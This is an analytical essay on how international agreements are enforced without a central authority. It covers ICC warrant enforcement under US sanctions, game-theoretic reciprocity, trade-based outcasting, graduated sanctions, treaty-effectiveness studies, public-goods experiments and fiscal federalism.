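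Two Libyan cases are more closely comparable, because both suspects had been officials connected with Mitiga prison in Tripoli. Italy arrested Osama Njeem on the court's warrant in January 2025, then released him after two days and flew him home. Italy blamed procedural defects, while critics cited its reliance on Libyan forces to stop migrants. The judges eventually referred Italy to the Assembly of States Parties. Germany, which relied less on those forces, arrested Khaled El Hishri on a secret warrant in July 2025 and had surrendered him by December, according to Parliamentarians for Global Action.

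In all these cases, what a government stood to lose by making an arrest predicts what happened better than its legal duty does. The Philippines surrendered Duterte when it was no longer a member of the court, while Mongolia, Tajikistan, Hungary and Italy were members and did not surrender the suspects on their territory.

Outside pressure can make states more willing to arrest suspects. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which also lacked a police force, indicted 161 people and had no fugitives left by 2011. NATO troops in Bosnia arrested some of them, and the European Union made progress towards membership conditional on cooperation with the tribunal. No comparable group of states is putting pressure on countries that host the Russian or Israeli leaders wanted by the International Criminal Court.

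### The American objection

The United States has never joined the court, and it objects to the court trying Americans or other nationals of non-member states without their government's consent. The rule of consent in treaty law gives this objection some support. Russia and China have also framed their opposition to international courts in terms of consent.

The court bases its jurisdiction over nationals of non-member states on where the crime took place. Any state may prosecute a foreigner for a crime committed on its territory without his government's consent, and states that join the Rome Statute allow the court to exercise that power too. The statute exposes Americans to trial for alleged crimes in member states, but it imposes no obligations on the United States. American governments have also accepted prosecutions of other non-members' nationals when it suited them, as when President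 Biden called the court's warrant for Putin justified.

The territorial argument is strong for soldiers and militia leaders but weaker for presidents and prime ministers in office. In 2002 the International Court of Justice ruled that a serving foreign minister was immune from prosecution in another country's courts. If Ukraine's own courts cannot try Putin while he is president, Ukraine may not be able to give the ICC the power to do so. The ICC's appeals judges held in 2019 that this immunity does not apply before international courts. Some international lawyers reject that reasoning, and in 2024 France, an ICC member, suggested that Netanyahu was immune because Israel had not joined the court. Neither objection applies to Duterte, because he had left office and his alleged crimes took place while the Philippines was a member.

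### How states put pressure on the court

In February 2025 President Trump signed an order authorising sanctions against court officials. American companies may not do business with people on the sanctions list, and foreign banks often avoid those people too because the banks need access to the dollar. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, told *Le Monde* that he had lost the use of Amazon, Airbnb, PayPal, Visa and Mastercard. In December 2025 two appeals judges voted with the majority against Israel in a dispute over the Gaza investigation, and the United States sanctioned both within three days. It has now sanctioned 13 judges and prosecutors, including the court's president, Tomoko Akane, according to Yeni Şafak's *ICC chief says US sanctions seek to 'obstruct course of justice'*.

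Russia has used its criminal courts. That same December a Russian court sentenced the ICC's prosecutor, Karim Khan, to fifteen years in prison in his absence and gave eight judges between three and a half and fifteen years. (Khan has since lost his post for unrelated reasons: the Assembly removed him in July 2026 for serious misconduct.)

On 9 October 2026 the United States extended its sanctions to the whole court. Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to dismantle the court "piece by piece" until it no longer threatened Americans, as JusticeInfo's *The US hits the ICC with sweeping sanctions* (2026) reports. Temporary licences permit many routine transactions until 7 April 2027, including salaries, rent, insurance and member states' contributions, according to Libnanews' *CPI* (2026). Human Rights Watch (2026), which is suing to overturn the sanctions, calls this six-month delay an ultimatum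 to member states.

Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions* (2026) reports that the court has already replaced Microsoft products with open-source software, ended a contract with a French insurer and paid staff part of their 2026 salaries early. Japan, the largest contributor, paid its annual share in advance. Diplomats have discussed moving the court's money to the European Central Bank, and want a solution to the banking problem by mid-February. Human Rights Watch wants the European Union to activate its blocking statute, which forbids European firms from obeying certain foreign sanctions. That law did little to keep European companies in Iran after the United States reimposed sanctions in 2018, because many cared more about the American market.

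Members are also leaving. In September 2026, Trump called on all of them to withdraw, as Anderson (2026) reports in *The US campaign against the ICC is heating up*. Human Rights Watch counts seven that decided to leave over the past year: Niger, Burkina Faso, Mali, Venezuela, Chad, Nauru and Tajikistan. It does not attribute all of these decisions to American pressure, and some states had other motives. Venezuela, for example, is under investigation by the court. A withdrawal takes effect after a year and does not end proceedings already under way, but each one reduces the number of countries whose police must carry out the court's warrants.

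The Assembly met in The Hague from 30 November, in a session due to end on 7 December. *Governing Under Siege* (Opinio Juris, 2026) reports that it had planned to meet in New York, but moved and cut the session from eleven days to eight because American sanctions and visa restrictions would have kept out court officials and some delegates. As the meeting opened, diplomats expected it to agree on who might lead talks with Washington but not on any reforms to offer, according to *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (van den Berg, 2026). Some privately favoured clarifying the court's power over serving leaders of non-member states, and one proposal would exempt soldiers on international missions.

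The members could not amend the statute by April. Changing the rules on jurisdiction or immunity requires the support of two-thirds of them and then ratification by seven-eighths, and Infokava cites an estimate that the first vote could come in December 2027 at the earliest. Anything they offer Washington before the deadline would have to be less formal, such as an understanding about which cases the prosecutor will pursue. That would be easier to reach than an amendment and harder for outsiders to detect.

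### What a warrant does without an arrest

A warrant can restrict where a leader travels. Putin stayed away from summits in South Africa in 2023 and Brazil in 2025, and a Kremlin aide cited the warrant as a reason before the second. South Africa had let Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, fly home in 2015 despite a warrant, and its own courts later ruled that this was illegal. A visit from Putin in 2023 would therefore have led to a complaint from the ICC and also a fight in South Africa's own courts, which a government may find harder to ignore.

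Warrants only partly restrict suspects' travel. Putin has travelled freely to non-members, including China and the United States, and Bashir visited many countries during the ten years he stayed in power under a warrant. The court found seven member states non-compliant over Bashir's travels. The Assembly also urges members to avoid non-essential contact with suspects, but each government decides what is essential.

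Evidence that the court deters atrocities is mixed. Jo and Simmons, in *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?* (2016), studied killings of civilians in countries with recent civil wars. Governments that had joined the court killed fewer civilians, and the court's investigations were associated with restraint. The effect on rebels was weaker and appeared mainly in groups that wanted recognition or foreign support. However, governments that expect to behave well may be more likely to join, and statistical controls can only partly remove this bias.

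In *The (In)compatibility of Peace and Justice?* (2017), a study of civil wars from 2002 to 2013, Alyssa Prorok found that the court's involvement made wars less likely to end where leaders had little to fear from punishment at home. She argues that a leader who could otherwise retire safely has a reason to keep fighting if peace might lead to his transfer to The Hague. Both findings can be true, since the risk of prosecution may discourage a government from starting a massacre and also discourage a leader who has already ordered one from giving up power.

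## How states enforce agreements without a central authority

Most international agreements have no prosecutor and no council that can order sanctions. The parties enforce them themselves, usually by withdrawing cooperation from a state that cheats. For example, a country may raise its own tariffs in response to an illegal tariff on its exports, or start ignoring its own fishing quota after a neighbour exceeds its quota. This is called reciprocity, and game theory can specify fairly precisely when the threat of it is enough to deter cheating.

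### When reciprocity works

Suppose two states agree to limit their catch in a shared sea. Each gains 3 a year if both keep to the limit, and 1 if both overfish. If only one overfishes, it gains 5 and the other gains nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In any single year, each state gains more by overfishing, whatever the other does, so each ends up with 1 instead of 3.

If the two states expect to share the sea indefinitely, cheating this year can cost them something later. Suppose each threatens to overfish for ever once the other has cheated. Call the gain from cheating T (5), the reward for cooperating R (3) and the gain when both cheat P (1). The weight d measures how much a state values a gain next year compared with the same gain this year. A state that cooperates gets R every year, while one that cheats gets T once and P every year after that. Adding up the two streams, with each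 later year discounted by d, shows that cheating does not pay if

d ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With these numbers, d must be at least 0.5. A government that expects to lose power within the year may value the future less than that, in which case reciprocity will not deter it.

This calculation holds only if the victim notices at once. If the victim takes four years to find out, the cheater collects 5 a year for four years before its gains fall to 1. For cooperation to last, d⁴ must then be at least 0.5, so d must be at least 0.84. Unreliable monitoring has a similar effect. If inspectors have a one-in-four chance of catching a cheater each year, d must be at least 0.8. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) shows that better monitoring makes deeper cuts possible in climate treaties, because a state that expects the others to catch it can resist a larger temptation to cheat.

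Barrett (1998) points out in *A Theory of International Cooperation* that permanent punishment is also hard to believe in. After a breach, both states would be better off starting again than overfishing for ever, and diplomats who meet regularly can agree to do so. A state that expects this has much less to fear from cheating. Barrett therefore turns to a strategy in which the cheater must return to the limit while the victim overfishes for as many years as the cheater did. The victim gains 5 a year during the penalty, compared with 3 if it forgives at once, so it has good reason to carry out the threat. In the fishing example, this strategy needs a weight of about 0.67, which is higher than 0.5 but still modest.

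### Why so few states join

Punishing a state that breaks an agreement is much harder when the agreement protects something all states share, such as the atmosphere. A state can raise tariffs on a single country that breaks a trade agreement, but if it responds to a broken climate treaty by polluting more, it harms every country. *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* calls retaliation that denies a benefit to the cheater alone "club reciprocity" and retaliation that hurts everyone "collective reciprocity". Collective reciprocity can sustain only treaties that are shallow or have few members.

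Barrett's model shows how severe the limit can be. In an example with 100 identical states, cutting pollution costs a state 1 and gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 0.3. A state that acted alone would lose 0.7, so none does, although each would gain 29 if all acted. States first decide whether to join a treaty. The members then do what is best for them as a group, and each outsider does what is best for itself. Barrett assumes that members keep every promise, so cheating does not affect the result.

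Only four states join. They produce a benefit of 1.2 for everyone, so each member gains 0.2 after subtracting its cost of 1, while each outsider gains the full 1.2. No member leaves, because the remaining three would each lose 0.1 by continuing, so they would stop and the leaver would lose its gain of 0.2. No outsider joins, because the four will act anyway and a fifth member would gain 0.5, compared with 1.2 for staying out. Unless somebody can fine the outsiders, the treaty stays at four members and achieves 4 per cent of the possible gain.

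The number of members is the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit. If the benefit is smaller, more states are needed before acting pays for the group, so each member's departure is more likely to end the treaty. Keeping the cost at 1 gives these results:

| Benefit to every state from each state that acts | States that join | Gain to each state if all acted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 29 |
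| 0.05 | 21 | 4 |
| 0.02 | 51 | 1 |
| 0.0101 | 100 | 0.01 |

All the states join only when there is almost nothing to gain from it.

Real treaties are larger than the small coalitions that models predict. Harstad reports in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* that the average environmental agreement has 25 members, and more than three-quarters have over five. Some are large because they require little of their members, as Downs and colleagues would expect. But the prediction of small coalitions also depends on the formulas used in the model. Karp and Simon (2012) note in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* that the consensus on small coalitions came from a few convenient examples. In another common version of the model, where deeper cuts become steadily more expensive, at most three states join, however large the benefit. If states expect one departure to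 set off others, the same version can sustain coalitions of 5, 8 or 13.

The number four is therefore not a forecast. The incentive behind it is harder to escape, because a state doesn't break a promise by staying out of a treaty.

### Outcasting

One way to enforce an agreement is to attach benefits to it that members can withhold from outsiders and cheats. In *Outcasting*, Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) use the title word for enforcement that denies the disobedient "the benefits of social cooperation and membership". This requires no force, and the institution that makes the rule can leave the exclusion to others. Medieval Iceland, one of their examples, had courts but no police, so when a court outlawed a man, it was up to his neighbours to refuse him food and shelter.

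At the World Trade Organization, a government that thinks another has broken trade rules can take it before a panel. The members adopt the panel's ruling unless all of them object, including the winner, so the loser cannot veto it. If the loser does not change its policy, the winner may ask permission to raise tariffs on the loser's goods, up to the value of the trade the winner is losing. Arbitrators settle the amount if the two sides disagree.

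In 2002 President George W. Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30 per cent on imported steel. The WTO's appeals judges ruled against them in November 2003, and the European Union prepared tariffs on $2.2 billion of American exports, including oranges from Florida, a state Bush needed for re-election. He lifted the steel tariffs in December. Antigua and Barbuda had less success after winning a case against American restrictions on online gambling. In 2007 arbitrators allowed it to suspend American intellectual property rights worth $21 million a year, but this was too little to matter to the United States, which kept the restrictions.

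Hathaway and Shapiro acknowledge that outcasting favours the powerful. The United States raised tariffs far above its WTO commitments in 2025. China and Canada retaliated, but the European Union suspended tariffs it had prepared on €93 billion of American goods and accepted a deal. The EU had a bigger economy than Antigua, but it also relied on the United States for its defence.

The WTO also no longer has a working appeals court. Its Appellate Body needs three judges to hear a case, and member states appoint them by consensus. The United States complained that the judges were making new law and blocked all appointments from 2017, which left the body with too few judges by December 2019. A government that loses before a panel can still appeal, but nobody can hear the appeal, so the panel's ruling has no legal effect and the winner cannot get permission to retaliate. Indonesia appealed in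 this way in 2022 after losing a case about its ban on nickel exports, and the United States did so in 2023 after losing one about steel.

Other members have partly repaired the system without American consent. In 2020 the European Union, China and others set up a substitute appeals procedure among themselves, which Japan and Britain later joined. The EU also changed its law so it could retaliate when an opponent appealed to the empty court. This restores the punishment, but the EU rather than a neutral judge now decides when retaliation is justified in such cases. If a government raises tariffs without a final ruling, its opponent also has a reason to treat them as a new breach.

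The Montreal Protocol of 1987 uses trade restrictions to encourage countries to join. Members had to stop trading the restricted chemicals with non-members, and later had to stop trading many products that contained them, such as refrigerators. As more countries joined, non-members had fewer trading partners for these goods, so staying out became more expensive. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992, partly to keep its markets. Barrett (2024) finds the same effect in MARPOL, a treaty on pollution from ships, and reports that over 99 per cent of oil is now shipped according to its standards.

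The threat of trade restrictions was also credible because members had their own reasons to impose them. Without the restrictions, factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty and exported the banned chemicals back. Barrett (1998) credits the threat with deterring free-riding under the Montreal Protocol and contrasts it with the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty that had no similar threat. But he notes that industrial countries gained so much from protecting the ozone layer that each would have banned the chemicals even if no other country had. The main task was to persuade poorer countries to join, which took money as well as trade threats. The Montreal Protocol's success is therefore weaker evidence that a treaty can work when it requires rich countries to do something they would rather avoid.

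The European Union can itself withhold benefits from a member that breaks its rules. If a member ignores a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, the court can fine it, and the European Commission can deduct unpaid fines from the funds it owes that member. In 2021 the court ordered Poland to suspend a disciplinary chamber that threatened the independence of its judges, then fined it €1 million a day when it refused. The Commission recovered about €320 million by deducting the money from Poland's EU funds, which did not require Poland's cooperation.

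Poland abolished the chamber in 2022 but replaced it with another body, and the next year the court halved the fine rather than lifting it because it judged the reforms incomplete. The Commission was also withholding tens of billions of euros in pandemic recovery money, so the fines were probably the smaller part of the pressure. A government can also decide to accept the cost, as Hungary did. In June 2024 the court fined it €200 million, plus €1 million a day, for ignoring a judgment on asylum seekers. Hungary refused to pay, the Commission deducted the money, and the government of the time kept its policy.

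The EU can make these deductions because it regularly pays money to its members, which few other international bodies do. Even the largest contributors to the EU budget receive farm subsidies and research money from it, but they could respond to a deduction by withholding their own payments. A member can also leave the EU.

All these methods stop working when the target has little left to lose. North Korea has continued to build nuclear weapons under sanctions that cut off most of its trade. A state that controls a benefit can also exclude others from it for its own purposes, not only to enforce a common rule. The United States used access to the dollar against the International Criminal Court, much as the court's supporters might wish to use it against a government sheltering a fugitive.

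### Small penalties in small communities

Outcasting is a heavy punishment for a minor breach, and communities that govern themselves often begin with much lighter penalties. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations. The systems that lasted tended to have graduated sanctions, which start small and increase for serious or repeated offences. In some Japanese villages, a guard who caught someone taking too much from the common land might demand a little money or sake. Serious or repeated offences could lead to ostracism and, as a last resort, banishment.

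Ostrom argued that small penalties work by reassuring people. Villagers were willing to follow the rules as long as they believed that most others did, and a minor fine showed everyone that the guards were watching. It also let a family in trouble break a rule once without becoming an enemy of the village. Because small penalties are easy to impose, they also largely avoid the problem of threats that nobody wants to carry out. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies of such communities in 2010 and found broad support for Ostrom's principles, although such studies cannot easily separate the effect of one rule from that of the others.

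States use graduated sanctions as well. Under the Montreal Protocol, the parties can respond to a breach first with help, then with a formal caution, and then by suspending some of the offender's rights under the treaty, including its trading rights. Japanese villages used a similar sequence, but several conditions that made it work there are missing between states.

Villagers in the communities Ostrom studied could usually see what their neighbours were doing, and no family was strong enough to ignore the rest. They could also keep strangers off their land, whereas nobody can exclude a country from a stable climate. Barrett adds that these communities lived under governments that could step in. One of Ostrom's best-known cases is the fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where a cooperative worked out rules for sharing the fishing spots. The fishers enforced the rules themselves, but national legislation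 had already given such cooperatives authority over local fishing.

Ostrom was cautious about applying local lessons globally. *Revisiting the Commons* (1999), which she wrote with four colleagues, lists obstacles including the number of participants, their cultural differences and the need for states to consent. Still, most treaties have far fewer than two hundred parties. A regional fishery shared by six states that can inspect one another's boats is much closer to Ostrom's cases than the climate is, and gradual penalties are more likely to work there.

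### Do states cheat, or do they fail?

Even mild punishment makes sense only if the state could have complied. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that most treaty breaches are not deliberate. Governments break rules because the wording is unclear, because they lack the money or administrative capacity to comply, or because social and economic change takes longer than the treaty allowed. Since sanctions do little to fix these problems, the Chayeses recommended clearer rules, regular reporting, help with settling disputes, and technical and financial aid. In a later book they added that treaties seldom authorise sanctions and that states seldom use those that are authorised.

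Russia's failure to meet its obligations under the Montreal Protocol fits this account well. In 1995 it told the other parties that it could not stop making ozone-depleting chemicals by the 1996 deadline. Its economy had collapsed, and it lacked the money to convert its factories. Foreign donors helped pay for closing them, and production ended in 2000. But the parties also restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals in the meantime, over its objections, so the case does not show that help alone would have been enough.

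Canada missed its Kyoto Protocol target even though the target was clear and Canada was a rich country with a capable civil service. It had promised to bring its emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but they rose instead. Under the protocol's rules, it would have had to make up the shortfall in the next commitment period, with a further 30 per cent added as a penalty. The penalty took effect only if a country stayed in the treaty, and Canada avoided it by giving notice of withdrawal in December 2011.

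Downs and colleagues replied to the Chayeses that states mostly sign shallow treaties, which need little punishment to enforce. The Chayeses may be right about most breaches of existing treaties, and Downs and colleagues may also be right about what would happen if states signed more demanding ones.

Barrett thinks both sides missed the larger problem, which is participation. Even if every state kept its word, as the states in his model do, most would still stay out of a demanding treaty. He also argues that a treaty strong enough to keep its members from leaving can deter them from cheating without further measures, because the worst thing a cheating member can do is behave as if it had left. This holds when members see breaches promptly. As Harstad points out, cheating can be more tempting than leaving, because the other members keep cooperating until they find out.

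### What 224 studies found

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the widest test of these ideas. The ten-year project searched 24,096 records in 11 databases and found 224 quantitative studies of what treaties had achieved, according to Hoffman's article for Democracy Without Borders, *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only 82 of the studies were good and detailed enough to combine statistically. Co-author Mathieu Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that these covered 53 of the more than 250,000 treaties that exist.

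Hoffman and colleagues sorted the treaties into six fields. Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, while treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average. In those five fields, they also compared treaties with and without four features: a complaints procedure, oversight, transparency rules, and enforcement, such as financial penalties or expulsion. Only enforcement was associated with better results.

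This result supports Downs and colleagues more than the Chayeses, who had relied heavily on transparency and oversight. But the comparison did not include money and technical help, the Chayeses' main remedy for states that lack the capacity to comply. Another result is harder to explain by enforcement. Studies that measured a treaty's effects from signing found the largest effects, those that measured from ratification found much smaller ones, and those that measured from entry into force found none, even though formal sanctions normally become available only at that last stage. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that negotiating and signing change behaviour through social pressure. Governments may also start complying early because they expect enforcement later, or sign after they have already begun to change.

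Trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they had an enforcement clause. Reciprocity could explain this, at least for trade, because a country can punish a violator by closing its market to that violator alone, even if the treaty has no clause allowing it. Alternatively, governments may sign trade agreements because their exporters already want them. The data are consistent with both explanations.

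The averages have other weaknesses. To combine outcomes as different as child labour and trade flows, the researchers converted each into a Z-statistic, which measures how clearly an effect stands out from chance. A large study of a small effect can score higher than a small study of a large one, so the results are a poor guide to how much good a treaty did. One advantage of the enforcement comparison is that the researchers planned it beforehand in their published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*. But the protocol's definition of enforcement included "naming and shaming", while the finding Poirier describes concerns specific sanctions imposed by a court, committee or other authority.

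The synthesis associates the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with worse human rights practices and more child labour. This result is especially hard to take at face value because nearly every country has joined the convention, which leaves hardly any outsiders to compare with the members. Human rights monitors have also become stricter over time, as Christopher Fariss argued in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014), so a country's rating can fall even while its conduct improves. Another explanation, which Poirier and Hoffman offer in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, is that repressive governments sign such treaties for diplomatic credit and face few consequences for breaking them.

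Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. Their evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because the states that accept a penalty clause may be the ones that already meant to comply. Simmons and Hopkins (2005) argue in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can restrain states even if those that join are already inclined to comply. This is plausible, but it makes the treaty's effect difficult to separate from the states' prior willingness.

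A penalty clause can also deter states from joining. If a proposed treaty with strict penalties attracts too few members to come into force, it produces no results to study, so its failure does not lower the average result for treaties with enforcement. Trade restrictions on non-members, like those in the Montreal Protocol, partly avoid this deterrent effect because they also penalise states that stay out.

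## What a central authority adds to coordination

Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* that "covenants, without the sword, are but words." He argued that even people willing to keep a bargain cannot rely on others to keep it, so whoever keeps their side first risks getting nothing back. They therefore need, he thought, a common power that frightens everyone into keeping their agreements. Hobbes also assumed that nobody is strong enough to do without this protection, because even the weakest person can kill the strongest by stealth or with the help of others.

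States without a common power behave much as Hobbes would expect. He observed that kingdoms fear invasion, and so try to weaken their neighbours and expand at their expense. Yet he never proposed a sovereign over kings. He thought rulers who stood ready for war also protected their subjects' livelihoods, and so spared them the misery of people with no government. In *The Anarchical Society* (1977), Hedley Bull developed this into a general reply to the argument that states, like individuals, need a common sovereign. States are less vulnerable than individuals, since they can stay on guard at all times and a single attack seldom destroys them. They are also far less equal, so a strong state would gain less from a common sovereign than the individuals Hobbes described, and would give up more.

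Nuclear weapons weaken this reply, because a poor country with a few missiles could now kill millions of people in the strongest one. They have also made their owners wary of fighting each other, which may be why nobody has rushed to create a sovereign. But a central authority can be useful even where nobody fears for their life. In Barrett's model of 100 states, no state threatens another and all keep their promises, but they miss out on 96 per cent of the possible gain because most stay out of the treaty.

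### How large the fine must be

In that example, a state that refuses to cut pollution saves the cost of 1 but loses its own benefit of 0.3, so it comes out 0.7 ahead. Now suppose an authority can fine any state that refuses, whether or not it signed a treaty. If the authority catches a refusal with probability p and charges a fine F, acting pays when

p × F > 0.7

An authority that catches every refusal needs a fine just above 0.7. If it catches half, the fine must exceed 1.4, and if it catches one in ten, the fine must exceed 7. With a fine that high, all 100 states act and each gains 29, compared with at most 1.2 under the voluntary treaty.

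If the threat of a fine worked and inspectors never made mistakes, no state would have to pay, and a fine of 7 might be no worse than one of 1.4. But if inspectors wrongly accuse a complying state one time in fifty, states can be fined even when they comply. The authority that catches one refusal in ten then has to raise its fine from 7 to 8.75 to maintain the incentive to comply.

A large fine also gives a state more reason to resist paying. The authority cannot impose a fine that would hurt the state more than defying the authority would, and defiance may hurt a nuclear power very little. Better inspection allows smaller fines, so an authority with good inspectors needs less coercive power.

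### Who pays for punishment

Punishing a state also costs the punisher. Suppose that forcing one reluctant state to comply would cost 2 in lost trade. Its compliance is worth 0.3 to each of the other 99 states, or 29.7 in total, but no state will spend 2 to gain 0.3, so each would rather leave the job to another. Economists call this second-order free-riding, because states free-ride on enforcement rather than on the original agreement. If the 99 states shared the cost equally, each would pay about 0.02.

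A central authority can collect states' contributions to enforcement in advance and punish violators itself. It can also fine states that do not pay their share, so that they cannot benefit from enforcement funded by others. The United Nations cannot impose such fines, since its only penalty for arrears is the loss of a state's vote in the General Assembly.

Pooling does not explain how such an authority comes to exist, because every state would still prefer that the others set it up and pay for it.

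### What experiments on punishment found

Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, tested whether people punish free-riders when it costs them money. They put 112 students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens a round. For every token a student put into a common project, each member of the group received 0.4 tokens, so the group received 1.6 tokens in total but the contributor got back only 0.4. In half the rounds, students could also pay to reduce another member's earnings after seeing what everyone had contributed.

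The option to punish raised the average contribution from 3.7 tokens to 11.5 in groups that changed every round, and from 7.5 to 17.0 in groups that stayed together. It should have made no difference if players were purely selfish, because they would never pay to punish. At first, punishment cost more than the extra cooperation was worth. The fixed groups earned more with punishment from the fourth round, but the changing groups did so only in the last two of ten rounds.

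These students had no central authority, so the result counts against Hobbes. However, it depends heavily on whom people punish. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a similar experiment with 1,120 people in 16 cities. With punishment available, groups in Boston contributed about 18 of their 20 tokens, and groups in Athens fewer than 6. In some cities, people punished generous contributors as much as free-riders, perhaps in revenge for earlier punishment. In some places, this cancelled the benefit of having punishment. Such behaviour was more common in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms of civic cooperation. Punishment by equals may therefore work worst where people most need a substitute for courts.

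Retaliation can also stop people from punishing others. In *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Good Games* (2008), Nikos Nikiforakis let players punish those who had punished them. About a quarter of punishments provoked retaliation, cooperators became less willing to punish, and groups earned less than they did without punishment.

People may choose to live under sanctions once they have seen the alternative. In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach had 84 participants choose, in each of 30 rounds, between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group whose members could not. Only about a third chose the sanctioning group at first. By the end, almost everyone had joined it and was contributing nearly everything, while contributions in the other group had fallen to nothing.

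Baldassarri and Grossman tested a central enforcer in *Centralized Sanctioning and Legitimate Authority Promote Cooperation in Humans* (2011), with 1,543 members of farming cooperatives in Uganda. In each group, one monitor, either elected or picked by lottery, had the sole power to punish. Central punishment raised contributions, and farmers contributed more when the monitor was elected. Consent therefore seems to make an enforcer more effective as well as more acceptable.

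Experiments with small groups can show that a threat of punishment changes behaviour, that people will sometimes pay to punish others, and that fear of revenge discourages them from doing so, but they cannot show that states would submit to an enforcer. A player in a laboratory has no army and cannot refuse a fine, because the experimenter's computer deducts it. In that sense, even the experiments on punishment by equals relied on a central authority, which imposed every fine the players chose. The players also began each round with equal resources, whereas a world authority would have to punish states that differ enormously in strength.

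### When common rules beat separate ones

Enforcing a common rule is worthwhile only if the rule is better than what states would have chosen separately. The economist Wallace Oates examined this problem for local and national governments in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972). Regions that decide separately ignore the benefits their spending brings to neighbours. A central government considers those benefits, but Oates assumed that it would provide the same level of public services everywhere, even if people in different regions wanted different levels.

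Simpson (2020), in *Centralized versus Decentralized Provision of Local Public Goods*, gives the formulas for two regions that each provide a public good, such as flood defences. Suppose a unit costs 1, and people in region 1 value the defences three times as highly as people in region 2. Let g₁ and g₂ be the amounts provided, and let k be the share of the benefit that comes from the other region's defences. It runs from 0, where people benefit only from their own region's defences, to 0.5, where they benefit equally from both. Each extra unit adds less than the one before, so benefits follow a logarithm:

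Region 1: 3[(1 − k) ln g₁ + k ln g₂]

Region 2: (1 − k) ln g₂ + k ln g₁

If region 1 decides alone, it adds units until the extra benefit to its own people, 3(1 − k)/g₁, equals the cost of another unit, 1. It therefore provides g₁ = 3(1 − k). By the same reasoning, region 2 provides 1 − k. As spillovers grow, each region provides less because more of the benefit goes to people it ignores.

A centre that must choose one level g for both regions maximises 4 ln g − 2g. The solution is g = 2, and the total benefit minus the cost is 4 ln 2 − 4, or about −1.23, however large the spillovers are. (The negative sign comes from using logarithms, and only differences between totals matter.)

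To get the total under separate provision, add the two regions' benefits, insert the amounts they choose and subtract the cost of 4(1 − k). The result is

(3 − 2k) ln 3 + 4 ln(1 − k) − 4(1 − k)

With no spillovers this equals about −0.70, so separate provision is better. This value falls as k rises and reaches −1.23 when k is about 0.197. Uniform central provision is therefore better once about a fifth of the benefit spills over, even though it gives region 1 less than the ideal amount and region 2 more. If both regions wanted the same amount, central provision would be better with any spillover.

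Besley and Coate (2003), in *Centralized versus decentralized provision of local public goods*, argue that the drawbacks of centralisation come from politics rather than uniform provision. Central governments can and do spend different amounts in different places. A benevolent central government would provide 3 − 2k in region 1 and 1 + 2k in region 2, where k is the weight residents place on the other region's public good, and would never do worse than separate regional governments. But when all regions share the bill, each region's representatives want more spending at home and less elsewhere.

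In one version of their model, one region's representative, chosen at random, controls the whole budget. If k is 0.2 and region 1's representative is chosen, region 1 gets 4.8 units and region 2 gets 1.2, and each region pays half the cost. The table compares both kinds of centre with separate provision, using the same demands of 3 and 1.

| Share of benefit that spills over (k) | Gain or loss from a uniform centre | Average gain or loss from a centre run by one region |
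|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.28 | −2.90 |
| 0.2 | +0.01 | −1.46 |
| 0.3 | +0.36 | −0.56 |
| 0.4 | +0.80 | +0.14 |
| 0.5 | +1.35 | +0.77 |

A centre that serves one region at a time is worthwhile only when k is above about 0.38, nearly twice the threshold for the uniform centre. The exact thresholds depend on the logarithms and the chosen demands, but a centre that favours some of its members needs larger spillovers to be worthwhile.

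This reasoning supports centralising only some subjects. It applies to emission cuts, because most of the benefit of one country's cuts goes to people abroad, but not to primary schools, which mostly benefit the country that runs them. Many spillovers are also regional rather than global, such as those along a river shared by four countries. *On the Optimal Allocation of Responsibilities* models a regional tier between local and central government, which leaves the centre with much less to do.

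### The United States before and after 1789

These models assume that the centre can collect the money it needs, but the first central government of the United States could not. Under the Articles of Confederation, in force from 1781, Congress could declare war, make treaties and ask the thirteen states for money and soldiers, but it could not tax anyone. In October 1781 it asked the states for $8 million for the following year, and by early 1783 it had received about $420,000. The law professor Calvin Johnson reports that Congress requested $3.8 million from the states in 1786 and received $663.

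Some states were short of money as well as unwilling to contribute. They had war debts of their own, and when Massachusetts tried to collect heavy taxes, farmers took up arms in Shays' Rebellion. But self-interest also mattered. Keith Dougherty found in *Collective Action under the Articles of Confederation* (2001) that states contributed more when they stood to gain locally, for instance when the fighting was nearby.

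Congress tried to raise its own income through a 5 per cent duty on imports, which required the consent of all thirteen states. Rhode Island refused in 1782, and New York blocked a second attempt in 1786.

Alexander Hamilton, in *Federalist* 15, a December 1787 essay in favour of a new constitution, blamed the failure on Congress making laws for states rather than for individuals. If a state ignored a requisition, Congress could only give up or send an army, so "every breach of the laws must involve a state of war". He added that when some states fell behind, the others asked why they should do more than their share, and cut their own payments. Contributions in Zurich fell in much the same way when students could not punish each other.

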